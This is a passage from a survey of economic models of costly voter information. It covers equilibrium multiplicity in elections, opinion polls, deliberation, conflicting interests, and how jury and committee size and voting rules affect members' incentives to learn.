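The second condition explains why there can be two equilibria. In a large electorate signals are weak, and a weak signal can sway only a voter who would be almost indifferent if she knew the vote was tied. With a prior of three to one for α, she is almost indifferent only if a tie is about three times as likely in β as in α, so the race must be somewhat closer in β. Either A wins narrowly in α and loses even more narrowly in β, or A wins in both states, but by slightly less in β. For ordinary cost functions, the condition roughly fixes the product of δ and x, at about 0.14/n for this prior, so voters can satisfy it with few uninformed A-votes and good signals or with many uninformed A-votes and poor signals.

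Heese's example has 21 voters, the same prior and the cost x^2.3. The table gives its two equilibria, along with those for 1,001 voters and the cost x^3.

| Voters and equilibrium | Vote for A without learning | Signals are right | A's expected share in α | A's expected share in β | A wins in α | A wins in β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, high information | 14% | 58.8% | 64.7% | 49.6% | 92% | 48% |
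| 21, low information | 33% | 55.0% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 97% | 89% |
| 1,001, high information | 0.8% | 53.2% | 53.5% | 47.3% | 99% | 4% |
| 1,001, low information | 12% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 55.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 21 voters, the right policy wins 82 percent of the time in the high-information equilibrium and 76 percent in the low-information one. If everyone voted for A, the right policy would win 75 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the right policy in the high-information equilibrium wins at least 95 percent of the time in each state. In the low-information one, 88 percent of voters still acquire a signal, but the signals are so weak that A wins in either state.

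Heese's theorem covers the case where C′(0) and C″(0) are both zero, in which Martinelli found that elections can succeed. If the prior favours A, there is one sequence of equilibria in which the right policy wins with probability approaching one, and another in which voters learn something but A wins with probability approaching one in both states. These are the only possible limits when voters learn and the outcome probabilities converge. The inefficient sequence exists even when information is very cheap, as with the cost function exp(−1/x), under which a signal that is right 55 percent of the time costs about two billionths of a voter's stake.

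The exception is a prior that leaves voters indifferent, so that wα equals wβ. Then nobody votes for A without learning, and the equilibrium with learning is unique. With 21 voters, an even prior and Heese's cost, signals are right about 60 percent of the time and the majority about 83 percent. With any imbalance, the second equilibrium returns once the electorate is large enough.

Martinelli's results for an even prior therefore still hold. Heese points out that Martinelli's theorem for uneven priors can be read as saying either that every equilibrium with learning succeeds or that at least one does. Only the second is true. An election can fail when nearly everyone is learning, as well as when nobody is.

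### How firm is the low-information equilibrium?

Models of costly turnout also have equilibria with high and low participation, but the high one tends to disappear when voters are unsure of one another's preferences or costs. *The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information* (Heese, 2022) reports that both learning equilibria survive such uncertainty, relying on a more general model in *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (2022). An earlier draft, *Large Elections with Costly Information and Conflict of Interest* (Heese, 2019), found that an equilibrium that follows the prior almost always exists, even when voters' interests conflict.

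Even if the low-information equilibrium survives uncertainty, it looks vulnerable to small changes in behaviour. In the 21-voter example, learners' precision at this equilibrium is 0.050. If it were 0.06 instead, and δ had settled at the 24 percent that leaves voters indifferent, each learner would do best with a precision of 0.073. Voters who kept adjusting in this way would move towards the high-information equilibrium. If precision fell slightly below 0.050, the best response would be lower still, and the electorate would move towards everyone voting for A and nobody learning. Voters in this example are therefore unlikely to stay at the low-information equilibrium for long.

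The same calculation shows that the reinforcement comes through changes in δ. At either equilibrium, if the others learned slightly more and δ stayed fixed, each voter would want to learn slightly less. But better signals also make learning more attractive than voting for A blindly. In the low-information equilibrium, that lowers δ and makes the race closer in both states, which gives each voter more reason to learn.

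### From equilibrium selection to political culture

Heese interprets the two equilibria as two political cultures. When a game has several equilibria, shared conventions and expectations settle which one people play, an idea that goes back to Thomas Schelling and Roger Myerson. Heese cites research showing that news consumption varies with social norms as well as with personal taste and cost. Some people follow politics as a civic duty, while others expect important news to reach them through friends or social media. Heese also suggests that campaigns to inform voters may achieve little if they don't change what voters expect of each other.

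The evidence shows that norms differ, but not that they work through the model's mechanism. Voters in Heese's model learn more because they expect a closer race. Someone who reads the news out of duty would read it even in a landslide, and duty, like a lower cost of learning, would raise learning even in a model with a single equilibrium. The model's incentives to learn are also small. With 1,001 voters, the cubic cost and a stake of $1,000, an extra percentage point of precision is worth about three cents in the high-information equilibrium and a fiftieth of a cent in the low one. Both figures would be far smaller in a national electorate. A better test, which the studies Heese cites don't run, would compare places with similar costs, stakes and priors, and check whether voters in the less informed ones also expect more lopsided races.

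### Opinion polls

If voters learn more when they expect a close race, a poll might help by showing them when it is close. Gomberg and Hoshino (2025) study this possibility in *Elections with Opinion Polls*. Each voter can investigate both the state and a poll of how everyone else is voting, and her payoff falls by λ for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy. She can therefore study the policies closely if the poll shows a close race and ignore them otherwise. In equilibrium, the poll must match how people actually vote. This can be pictured as a long campaign in which voters, one at a time, look at the latest poll, investigate if they think it worthwhile and revise their choice, after which a new poll appears.

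The equilibrium has a simple form. Imagine that all N voters toss coins that land on A with the same probability p. Then multiply the weight of every result in which the right policy wins by e^(1/λ), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the prior is even, the coins are fair, so the right and wrong policies start with equal weight. The probability of the right choice is therefore

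e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)),

or 73 percent when λ is 1. The number of voters has dropped out. Gomberg and Hoshino prove that the formula also holds for uneven priors, for supermajority rules and in the presence of partisans, provided neither group of partisans is a majority. In each case p adjusts to offset the imbalance. What doesn't stay constant is accuracy in each state. If λ is 1 and α is 60 percent likely, the election is right 87 percent of the time in α but only 52 percent in β.

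Without a poll, a large electorate with the same costs and an even prior chooses the right policy about 65 percent of the time. Entropy costs behave like quadratic costs when precision is low, so by Martinelli's theorem accuracy approaches a limit between one half and one as the electorate grows. The poll raises accuracy because voters respond to near-ties. With 1,001 voters and λ = 1, the right policy wins by one vote 2.7 times as often as it loses by one.

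Gomberg and Hoshino link this jump to a dispute about American elections. Many researchers treat candidates who barely win as comparable to those who barely lose. But some studies find that incumbents win more than their share of close US House races. Pollsters cover these races more heavily than most of the other races used in such studies. If polls help better candidates win narrowly, the comparison is flawed. The pattern fits the theory, but well-aimed campaign spending or manipulation of the count could also produce it.

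Polls only partly solve Heese's coordination problem. Gomberg and Hoshino suggested in a 2024 draft that polls could help voters coordinate their learning, and with a poll there is indeed only one equilibrium in which voters learn. It is always more accurate than following the prior, while Heese's low-information equilibrium is no more accurate than that in a large electorate. But the equilibrium with learning exists only if neither state's prior probability exceeds the accuracy in the formula. With λ at 1, the 75 percent prior in Heese's example is too high, and nobody learns.

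Even when the informed equilibrium exists, everyone may instead vote the same way. The poll then shows a landslide and gives voters no reason to investigate, so a poll can also keep voters uninformed. For large electorates and priors close to even, Gomberg and Hoshino prove that the informed equilibrium with a poll beats every equilibrium without one, and they conjecture that the result is more general. In their model, the poll covers the whole electorate and reports voting intentions correctly. As for whether voters would answer truthfully, Jo (2023) found, in a model with free information, an equilibrium in which everyone does. That poll can help the election aggregate information, although the candidate who leads in it may lose.

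### Public deliberation

Unlike a poll, deliberation can reveal why people intend to vote as they do. In *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* (Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, 2024), citizens first choose how much to learn, as in Martinelli's model with an even prior. They then tell everyone their signal and its precision, at no cost, and finally vote. Because they all want the same thing and believe one another, they have no reason to lie, and everyone votes for the policy that the pooled evidence favours.

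Deliberation has two opposite effects on learning. It makes free-riding easier, since a citizen can use other people's evidence without gathering any herself. But it also gives a well-informed citizen more influence, because she can change everyone's vote. As a result, there is always an equilibrium in which one political expert does all the learning and the rest follow her advice. This can't happen without deliberation, because a lone informed voter would control only one ballot.

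The expert learns until C′(x) equals 1, or becomes certain if C′(1/2) is 1 or less. The size of the electorate doesn't affect how much she learns, because her advice always decides the result. If three citizens each have a stake of 1 and a cost of 2x², then without deliberation each one's signal is right 62 percent of the time, and the majority is right 67 percent of the time. With an expert, the decision is right 75 percent of the time.

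In this example, voters can still all learn the same amount when they deliberate, and in general they do when information is costly enough and its marginal cost rises at a non-decreasing rate. Whatever the signals, the same policy then wins with or without deliberation, because the pooled evidence favours whichever policy most signals support. Deliberation only makes the vote unanimous and the voters more confident.

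When learning takes little effort, citizens who can talk to each other no longer all learn the same amount. Suppose learning lowers a citizen's payoff by x²/2, where x is how far the accuracy of their signal exceeds one half. Without deliberation, each of the three citizens would have a signal that is right 81 percent of the time and a net payoff of 0.857. With deliberation, one of them could give up 0.125 to become certain, tell the others, and have a net payoff of 0.875. The others would then have no reason to learn, and the decision's accuracy would rise from 90 to 100 percent.

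Deliberation can make an electorate less accurate when learning a little takes almost no effort but becoming certain takes a lot. Suppose the cost of learning is 4x³. Without deliberation, 1,001 citizens would be right about 94 percent of the time, rising toward 100 percent as the electorate grows. With deliberation, citizens may instead rely on a single expert. She would stop learning when her signal is right 79 percent of the time, so the electorate would be right 79 percent of the time, whatever its size. Domènech-Gironell and colleagues prove that, when costs of this kind are high enough and the electorate is large, the equal-learning and expert equilibria both exist and the expert one is less accurate. If the cost is high enough, there can also be equilibria with three, five or any other odd number of equally informed experts. The number must be odd because one more signal, added to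 an odd number of equally good ones, can at most create a tie, so it would not improve the decision. Deliberation thus allows more equilibria but does not determine which one citizens reach.

An expert equilibrium may still help with the problem that Heese identified. Domènech-Gironell and colleagues report that one exists even when voters' preferences are biased towards one policy and the electorate is large. The expert knows that her advice will be decisive, so her incentive to learn doesn't depend on a close race. But the result requires one citizen to gather information for the whole electorate, and a signal good enough to guide a national decision may cost far more than any one person stands to gain.

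The result also depends on every citizen hearing every signal. Suppose citizen 1 has a signal for A that is right 80 percent of the time, and citizens 2 and 3 each have a signal for B that is right 70 percent of the time. Together the two B signals outweigh the A signal. If citizen 1 can talk to both of the others but they can't talk to each other, each of them sees one A signal and one weaker B signal, and sincerely votes for A. Only citizen 1 knows that B is more likely to be right. Even though all three want the same outcome, she would do better to mislead one of the others, so that their votes split and hers decides.

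These conditions matter in practice because governments are using deliberation more often. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted almost 300 deliberative processes with randomly chosen citizens between 1980 and 2020, most of them from about 2010 onwards. Domènech-Gironell and colleagues conclude that organisers should give participants easy access to information as well as a place to talk. Their model supports this advice most strongly where becoming fully informed would otherwise take too much effort for any participant alone.

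## Costly information when voters want opposite things

The same news can draw some voters towards a policy and drive others away. If two candidates are both near the centre and nobody is sure which is further left, finding out would lead left-leaning and right-leaning voters to prefer different candidates. Suppose a majority prefers A only in state α, and a minority prefers A only in state β. Carl Heese calls the majority aligned and the minority contrarian. Each voter knows her group but not the state.

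When information is free, a large electorate elects the policy that an informed majority would choose, provided Bhattacharya's monotonicity condition holds. If everyone has a signal of precision x and follows it, and the aligned make up a share λ > 1/2 of the electorate, the expected vote share of the majority's policy is 1/2 + λx − (1−λ)x, which is above one half in both states. But this calculation gives both groups the same precision. In Heese's *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (2022), voters choose how much to learn, and the larger group can then lose in both states.

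Heese's 2020 paper has a simple case in which a voter can either buy certainty at a fixed price or stay ignorant. Suppose 60 percent of voters are aligned and have little at stake, while 40 percent are contrarians with a lot at stake, and only the contrarians buy. The contrarians all vote for the policy that is better for them, while the aligned voters cannot tell the states apart and split evenly. The minority's policy then gets an expected 70 percent of the vote, and with 31 voters it wins 99 percent of the time. Voters in both groups would pay up to about half a percent of their stake for certainty, but the contrarians' stakes are much larger, so at some prices only they buy.

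### Voters who learn and voters who cancel out

In the 2022 paper's opening example, voters choose how precise their information is, and precision x costs x^d/d. The prior is even. Some members of each group are unbiased, so both mistakes are equally bad for them. Others lean towards A and lose three times as much if A is wrongly rejected as if it wrongly passes, and an equal number lean the other way.

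A leaning voter would change her vote only on a signal that is right more than 75 percent of the time. If a signal costs x²/2, where x is its accuracy above 50 percent, a signal that accurate costs more than 0.031. With 1,001 voters, the chance of a tie is at most 2.5 percent. If the smaller of her two possible losses from a wrong result is 1, even a perfect signal is worth at most 0.013 to her. She therefore learns nothing and votes as she leans, and on average the votes of leaning voters on the two sides cancel out.

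Unbiased voters, like Martinelli's moderates, can use even a weak signal. His rule for the amount x that they learn becomes p × k = x^(d−1), where p is the chance of a tie and k is the voter's stake. The majority's policy therefore leads if the aligned voters' total precision exceeds the contrarians'.

Heese works this out for 31 unbiased voters, with the majority's stake fixed at 1. The text makes the aligned voters the majority, but the table's note gives their share as one third. It must be two thirds, because with quadratic costs the table shows an even race when each contrarian has twice as much at stake, which requires twice as many aligned voters as contrarians. With this correction, the equilibrium equations give the following results, which hold in each state.

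| Contrarian's stake | Quadratic cost (d = 2): majority's policy wins | Cubic cost (d = 3): majority's policy wins | Cubic cost: aligned voter's signal is right | Cubic cost: contrarian's signal is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 94% | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 86% | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 50% | 77% | 83% | 97% |
| 3 | 31% | 75% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 21% | 75% | 84% | 100% |

The paper prints 65 and 35 percent where the table above has 69 and 31. The other win rates agree.

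Heese reads the two cost columns as evidence that stakes matter less when a little information has a low cost. That is true in the model, since precision rises in proportion to the stake when d is 2 but only to its square root when d is 3. A minority of one third therefore needs more than twice the majority's stake when d is 2 and more than four times when d is 3. The cubic column, however, stops at 75 percent because contrarians with a stake of 3 are already certain and cannot learn more. Ties are rarer in larger electorates, so this ceiling matters less. With 1,001 voters, cubic costs and a stake of 5, the minority's policy wins about 76 percent of the time.

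Conflict also leads the majority to learn more. As the contrarians' stake rises from 0 to 4, the accuracy of the aligned voters' signals rises from 71 to 84 percent, because the contrarians' votes make the race closer. In a 2019 draft, Heese found that voters learn more when there is more conflict, but total welfare never rises, since the informed votes of the two groups offset each other.

### Why stakes count twice

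In the general model, voters' leanings vary continuously, and the set-up does not guarantee that uninformed votes cancel. They cancel in equilibrium because voters learn enough to affect the result only if the race is close. Nearly everyone in a large electorate is uninformed, so a close race requires the uninformed to split almost evenly.

Suppose two thirds of voters are aligned, thresholds of doubt in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prior probability of α is 0.6. Uninformed voters split evenly only if they would consider the two states equally likely given a tie, so a tie must be one and a half times as likely in β as in α. With 1,001 voters, a small difference in the winner's expected vote share is enough, such as about 53.3 percent in α and 53.0 percent in β.

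As in Oliveros's model, the voters who learn are those near indifference. Larger stakes raise a group's total precision in two ways. Each learner chooses a better signal, and better signals can sway people further from indifference, so more people learn. Each effect multiplies the total by the stake to the power 1/(d−1). Heese therefore measures a group's power by the number of its members near indifference, times the average of their stakes raised to the power

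κ = 2/(d−1).

If d is above 3, there is an equilibrium in which, as the electorate grows, the more powerful group's policy wins with probability approaching one in each state, whatever the prior. Heese calls this a tug-of-war. If d is below 3, total precision falls too fast to affect the result, and large electorates follow the prior. For costs of this form, the condition d > 3 is equivalent to C‴(0) = 0, which Martinelli identified in 2007.

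In one example, there are 1,001 voters, one third of whom are contrarians. The prior is even, the cost is x⁵/5 and thresholds are evenly spread. If the nearly indifferent members of both groups have a stake of 1, the majority's policy wins about 98 percent of the time. If the contrarians' stakes are four times as large, each policy is equally likely to win. If they are nine times as large, the minority's policy wins 98 percent of the time. In that case, 67 percent of contrarians learn, and their signals are right 92 percent of the time, while 39 percent of aligned voters learn, and their signals are right 74 percent of the time.

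### Access, agreement and distraction

In the general version of Heese's model, a voter whose information costs twice as much behaves like one with half as much at stake. Committee insiders therefore have an advantage because they can learn at lower cost, and a website that helps a poorly informed group compare candidates can reduce it. Cutting everyone's costs by the same percentage leaves the balance of power unchanged. But a higher d makes the first steps of learning cheaper relative to later ones, so stakes matter less and the size of each group matters more. The 2019 draft describes information in this case as "too cheap" to protect a minority.

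A group also loses power if its members disagree about which state is likely. Heese's 2023 slides illustrate this with voters whose priors for α are 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. In a large electorate, only voters with a prior of 1/2 learn. Suppose the stakes are equal and the majority has two thirds of the voters, but only 40 percent of its members have a prior of 1/2, compared with 90 percent of the minority's. The majority's learners then make up 27 percent of the electorate and the minority's make up 30 percent, so the minority wins.

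Uneven stakes within a group have a similar effect when d is above 3, because doubling one person's stake then less than doubles her contribution. If d is 5, a group in which everyone has a stake of 4 has twice the power of a group of the same size in which a quarter of the members have a stake of 16 and the rest have almost none. The average stake is the same in both groups.

The 2020 paper also describes how outsiders can exploit this. Flooding one group with irrelevant content reduces its power, because some members receive noise instead of the evidence they sought. The targeted voters also learn less, because they expect some of their effort to be wasted. With enough noise, the group loses in both states, even if the content never argues for either policy.

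Voters with extreme views have almost no influence on this contest, since no signal they could feasibly acquire would change their minds. Matějka and Tabellini (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in a model where candidates choose their platforms. In that model, extreme voters are the most attentive because small changes in policy affect them most, and candidates cater to them. According to Heese, the results differ because a small platform change matters to an extremist, but news about two fixed policies rarely changes her vote.

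### The other equilibria

The tug-of-war is one of three kinds of equilibrium when d is above 3 and the prior does not split the electorate evenly. Voters learn least in the equilibrium that follows the prior, where the winner's lead is so large that nobody has much reason to investigate.

The third equilibrium lies between the other two and resembles the low-information equilibrium that Heese found when voters share a common interest. The race is close and voters learn a noticeable amount, yet the same policy wins in both states. The winner is the policy that most voters favour given the prior if the aligned are more powerful, and the other policy if the contrarians are.

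To see why, suppose most voters would choose B based on the prior. Uninformed voters split evenly only if a tie makes them more confident of α, so the race must be closer in α. If the contrarians are more powerful, A's vote share is lower in α than in β. When the same candidate wins in both states, the race can then be closer in α only if that candidate is A. So A wins in both states, even though most voters initially preferred B and a majority would still prefer B if they knew the state was β.

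Heese suggests that frequent close elections are a sign of an intense but working democracy. The middle equilibrium weakens that inference, because elections there are also close but their results do not depend on the state of the world.

### Has aggregation failed when the minority wins?

When contrarians win the tug-of-war, B wins in α and A wins in β, the reverse of what an informed majority would choose. By the usual definition, information aggregation has failed. But the result still depends on the state, unlike in an election that A wins in both states, so the electorate has pooled its information, and the minority has benefited.

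It is less clear that this result is bad. The 2020 paper considers electorates without partisans where the two groups have the same distribution of leanings and stakes are independent of leanings. If d is above 3, the policy with the greater weighted welfare wins the tug-of-war, with each voter's stake raised to the power κ. Heese interprets this as giving each citizen a decision weight proportional to how informed she is. When d is just above 3, κ is almost 1 and the election nearly maximizes total welfare. As d increases, κ falls towards 0 and the election comes closer to a head count.

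In the reform where 51 percent of citizens gain 1 each and the other 49 percent lose 100 each, the minority wins for any d between 3 and about 231, provided that the conditions above hold and nobody knows at the outset which group each policy will benefit. In the example with 1,001 voters and ninefold stakes, the minority's victory raises total welfare by about 2,300, while all voters together spend about 0.6 on information. Heese proves that this total cost approaches zero as the electorate grows.

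Under the weighted rule, either side can still win when the other has more at stake in total. If d is 5 and a third of voters have three times as much at stake as the rest, total welfare favours the minority, but the majority wins because the minority would need more than four times as much at stake per voter. The minority can win despite having less at stake when stakes in the majority are uneven. Suppose a quarter of a two-thirds majority have a stake of 16 and the rest almost nothing, while every minority voter has a stake of 5. The minority wins, although the majority has 60 percent more at stake in total. Unequal access to information can also let the side with less at stake win. Older people may care most about health policy but find online information harder to use, so a younger group with less at stake could win by learning more.

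Heese's argument also depends on people with more at stake learning more. Political scientists have long found that people know more about the issues they care about, a pattern known as the issue publics hypothesis. This supports that step of the argument, but not the claim that learning responds to the chance of a tie. A group that follows politics out of habit would gain the same influence whatever it had at stake.

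### Other ways for stakes to count

Krishna and Morgan (2011, 2015) had already shown that a large election with voluntary, costly voting can maximize total welfare, because turnout depends on how much people have at stake. In Heese's model voting is free and everyone votes, but uninformed votes cancel out, so a group that learns nothing has about as little influence as one that stays at home.

Vote buying is a closer parallel. Under quadratic voting, where v votes cost v², a voter buys votes until the price of one more equals its value to her, so her votes are proportional to her stake. Lalley and Weyl (2018) showed that large elections of this kind maximize total welfare. With costly information, the corresponding cost of precision is close to cubic. It must rise faster than the cost of votes to keep a group's influence proportional to its stakes, because stakes affect both how many people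 learn and how much each of them learns.

All of this assumes that voters know which side of the conflict they are on. A farmer voting on trade policy, for example, knows that she is a farmer. *The Political Economy of Zero‐Sum Thinking* (2025) studies voters who do not know who, or how many, would gain from a policy. A rational voter may then oppose a policy because others support it, since their support may mean that the gains will go to them rather than to her. This can happen even when voters' interests are largely aligned.

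## Committees that must gather their own information

Economists treat setting up a jury or hiring panel as a design problem. The designer chooses the number of members, which nobody does for a national electorate, as well as the voting rule and sometimes how members report and discuss what they know. She wants members to gather evidence and use it well, but the rule that leads them to use evidence best may not give them the strongest reason to gather it.

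In most of the models, members are identical and all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each can buy one signal of fixed precision or stay uninformed, whereas Martinelli's voters could choose any precision. Nobody sees whether the others have bought a signal.

### One juror too many

Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, the right verdict is worth 1 to each juror, and an independent signal that is right 75 percent of the time costs 0.06. Three jurors decide by majority. If a juror's two colleagues have both gotten signals, she can change the verdict only when they disagree, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. In those cases her signal raises the chance of the right verdict from 50 to 75 percent, so it is worth 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.094 to her, more than it costs. If all three get signals, the jury is right 84 percent of the time.

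Suppose a fourth juror joins, uninformed jurors can abstain, and a coin toss settles ties. As in the deliberation model, a fourth signal does not improve a decision based on three equally good ones, so it is not an equilibrium for all four jurors to learn. In the symmetric equilibrium, each juror learns with a probability that makes the others indifferent between learning and not learning, and the jury does worse than a jury of three.

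| Jurors | Chance that each one learns | Average number who learn | Chance that nobody learns | Verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 56% | 2.2 | 4% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 37% | 2.2 | 6% | 77.3% |
| 12 | 18% | 2.2 | 9% | 76.6% |

Beyond four jurors the average number who learn hardly changes, but it varies more from trial to trial, and sometimes nobody has paid attention.

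Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, made this point against American judges who had said that six-person juries were inferior to twelve-person ones. In his model, a larger jury can be less accurate because each juror has less reason to listen in court. In the table, twelve jurors are also less accurate than six, but by less than one percentage point.

The result also depends on every juror behaving alike. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, pointed out that some jurors may never pay attention while the rest play as if they were a smaller jury. If three of the twelve jurors always learn and nine never do, the verdict is right 84 percent of the time, the same as with a jury of three. But the model doesn't determine which jurors learn, and they can't settle this by choosing an equilibrium that everybody prefers, because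 attentive jurors want to share the work among more people while inattentive ones want the most accurate verdict.

Counting the jurors' effort can strengthen the case for small juries. Bag and colleagues found that when getting a signal takes 0.1 in effort instead of 0.06, accuracy minus total effort is highest with a single judge. Their measure counts the benefit of a right verdict only once, however many people gain from it. If a whole society gains, accuracy matters much more than the jurors' effort.

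### How bad is a committee that is too large?

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, also found that larger committees can do worse, but that the loss is small. In their model, each member decides whether to buy a signal, and the committee then pools the signals and makes the best decision they support. Up to a certain size, the only equilibrium has every member buying a signal. The best committee is that size or one member larger. Any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, leaves society better off than a committee two members smaller than the best size.

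One of their examples has 100 citizens, signals that are normally distributed around the truth, and a cost of 0.0001 per signal. Every member learns in committees of up to 11, and the best size is 12. A committee of 11 makes the wrong decision about 4.6 times in 10,000, and a committee of ten about 7.8 times. If all 100 citizens serve and each learns with the same probability, about 14 percent, the decision is wrong about 5.2 times in 10,000. Free-riding still leaves committees with too little information. Society would gain from having 20 signals, but no member would acquire a twelfth if she knew that eleven others had acquired theirs.

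The difference from Mukhopadhaya's result comes mainly from the signals. Koriyama and Szentes assume that each extra signal is worth less than the last, and that the proportional drop shrinks as signals accumulate. Normally distributed signals satisfy this if the committee starts out indifferent between the two decisions, or if the signals are precise enough. Signals that can only be "guilty" or "innocent", all equally reliable, do not satisfy it, because every second one is worthless when the committee starts out indifferent. A juror may end up nearly certain or barely leaning one way, and the chance of finding strong evidence is a reason to look for it even when many others are looking too. Koriyama and Szentes therefore think their assumption suits committees whose members talk to each other, while the two-valued signals suit committees whose members only vote.

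Their theorem is useful to a designer who does not know what information costs. She loses little by making the committee too large but can lose a great deal by making it too small. In the example, a single member would be wrong 16 percent of the time. The comparison leaves out the cost of each added member, such as a juror's lost day of work.

### When unanimity can work

The voting rule also affects how much members learn, because it determines how often one vote is decisive. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, proved that, regardless of members' preferences or the cost of information, a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

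On a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If the defendant is guilty and each juror votes on a signal that is right 60 percent of the time, that happens in 0.4 percent of trials, so jurors have almost no reason to learn. If the signals are right 95 percent of the time, it happens in 57 percent. When eight votes are enough to convict, a juror is decisive in 24 percent of trials of guilty defendants if signals are right 60 percent of the time, but in only 0.1 percent if they are right 95 percent of the time. The share of jurors who vote to convict a guilty defendant is usually close to the accuracy of their signals, so a vote is most often decisive when the share required to convict is also close to that accuracy.

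A designer who greatly fears wrongful convictions may still do better with a rule that falls short of unanimity. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, and each juror loses 1 from a wrongful acquittal and 106 from a wrongful conviction. If each signal is correct 60 percent of the time, eleven unanimous votes to convict would not justify a conviction, but twelve would. The twelfth signal is then worth about 0.0002 to each juror. In a jury of 14 that needs 13 votes, the last signal is worth about 0.0006. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, proved that a committee using the statistically best rule can get all its members to learn exactly when the last signal is worth its cost. So if the cost is low enough for everyone on the unanimous jury of twelve to learn, it is also low enough for the jury of 14, which decides better. But with the same preferences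 and signals that are correct 90 percent of the time, a unanimous jury of three is the best of the juries that use a simple vote threshold whenever a signal costs between 0.11 and 0.31.

### Committees that talk before they vote

Persico's jurors do not talk to each other, but *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is*, an earlier draft by Gerardi and Yariv (2002), showed that once members can communicate, every threshold from two votes to all but one allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A trusted mediator could collect everyone's information, work out a verdict and tell all twelve jurors to vote for it. If the other eleven obey, no single juror can change the result under any of these thresholds, so none has a reason to disobey. A jury that needs ten votes can therefore achieve anything it could achieve if it needed seven. Two rounds of public discussion can replace the mediator.

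If one juror prefers acquittal whatever the evidence, a jury that must be unanimous can never convict, but a twelve-person jury that needs only eleven votes still can.

The theorem compares the outcomes that are possible under each rule and does not predict which one a jury will reach. Jurors follow the mediator because no single vote can change the outcome, so they would be equally willing to follow bad advice. Given this result, the designer's problem is to choose how the final decision depends on what members report, rather than which vote threshold to use.

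### Deliberately wasting evidence

If the designer can commit in advance to any such rule, she may do better by sometimes ignoring the evidence. In a committee of five whose signals are again right 75 percent of the time but now cost more, at 0.055 each, the fifth signal is worth only 0.053 under majority rule, so the five will not all learn. The largest committee in which everyone learns has three members and is right 84 percent of the time. If the designer instead commits to follow unanimous and 4–1 majorities, but to side with the minority 19 percent of the time after a 3–2 vote, each signal is worth just enough to make all five learn. The committee's decision is then right 86 percent of the time.

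This works because close votes are more likely when a member has not learned. The five members split 3–2 in 35 percent of cases if they all learn, and in 45 percent if one of them votes without learning. Making close votes less reliable therefore penalizes carelessness, even if nobody knows who was careless.

Gerardi and Yariv proved that, when the cost of information is low enough and the pool of possible members is large, the best rule generally wastes some evidence in this way. At higher costs, it may waste none. In one of their examples, where signals are right 85 percent of the time and cost 0.035, the best committee has three members and uses all their evidence. The effect of committee size can also be erratic. In another example, no rule can get exactly five members to learn, but some rules can get six or seven to do so.

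The result goes beyond Persico's because he considered only rules that compare the number of votes with a fixed threshold. The best of those is the one the designer would choose if she already had the evidence. The 3–2 rule in the example isn't a threshold rule, since it treats a narrow majority differently from a wide one.

Li (2001) had found a similar benefit in a model where members choose how precise their signals are and everyone sees the results. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen 2009) explains why. A committee that already favours a project gains little from more evidence, because it will probably approve the project anyway. If it commits to a stricter standard than it will later want to apply, its decision becomes less certain in advance, so evidence becomes more valuable. Making the standard slightly stricter than the best one for given evidence barely worsens the decision,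 and the benefit of the extra effort it encourages is larger. Some excess caution is therefore always worthwhile, and Li and Suen expect more of it in larger committees, where free-riding is worse.

They suggest that this could explain why criminal juries, which are larger, apply a stricter standard than civil ones. A simpler explanation is that people think it worse to imprison an innocent defendant than to wrongly make one pay damages. That would justify a strict standard even if jurors paid full attention, so the difference between the courts is weak evidence for the theory.

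All these rules require a committee to stick to a decision that every member can see is worse. After a 3–2 vote, for example, all five members would rather follow the majority. Koriyama and Szentes doubt that committees can usually bind themselves to such rules, so they consider only committees that take the best decision on the evidence they have. A written rule such as a supermajority requirement is easier to keep than a promise to overrule narrow majorities at random.

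Committee members typically study the evidence in private, so the designer usually cannot see who has learned. If she could see this, she could get everyone in a large enough committee to learn by threatening to decide against the evidence whenever someone had not.

A rule that overrides some majorities can be useful even when information takes no effort to gather. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024) studied jurors who are more eager to convict than the lawmaker is. The best rule is to convict only if neither too many nor too few jurors vote to convict. Kattwinkel and Winter also find this pattern in ancient Jewish law.

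### Asking members one at a time

A committee can also save effort by not asking every member to gather information. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, showed that one of the best possible procedures is to pick members at random, one by one, and ask each to gather a signal and report it. The designer doesn't tell them their place in the order or what others have reported.

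If the same 75 percent signal costs 0.11, three members voting together will not all learn, because each signal is worth only 0.094. The designer can instead ask two members, and a third only if they disagree. This produces the same decision as majority rule with three signals, which is right 84 percent of the time, but uses 2.4 signals on average.

The designer asks the third member only when the first two signals conflict, so the third signal is worth 0.25. The first and second signals are worth 0.094 each, which is less than a signal costs, so those members would not learn if they knew their positions. If the designer keeps positions secret, a member who is asked must allow for the chance that she is third. Averaged over the three positions, her signal is worth 0.118, which is more than it costs, so she learns.

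Gershkov and Szentes also characterised the best procedure for a designer who always follows the evidence. She stops collecting reports once she is confident enough, and the confidence she requires falls with every report. In the example, she does not stop after one report but does stop after three that split 2–1, although that split is no stronger as evidence than a single report. If signals are imprecise enough, the designer loses nothing by always following the evidence. If they are easy enough to obtain, she could again do better by sometimes ignoring it.

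This procedure fits a manager who consults experts privately. It suits a jury less well, because jurors all sit through the same trial, so not asking some of them doesn't save them the effort of attending.

### Paying members and sharing their costs

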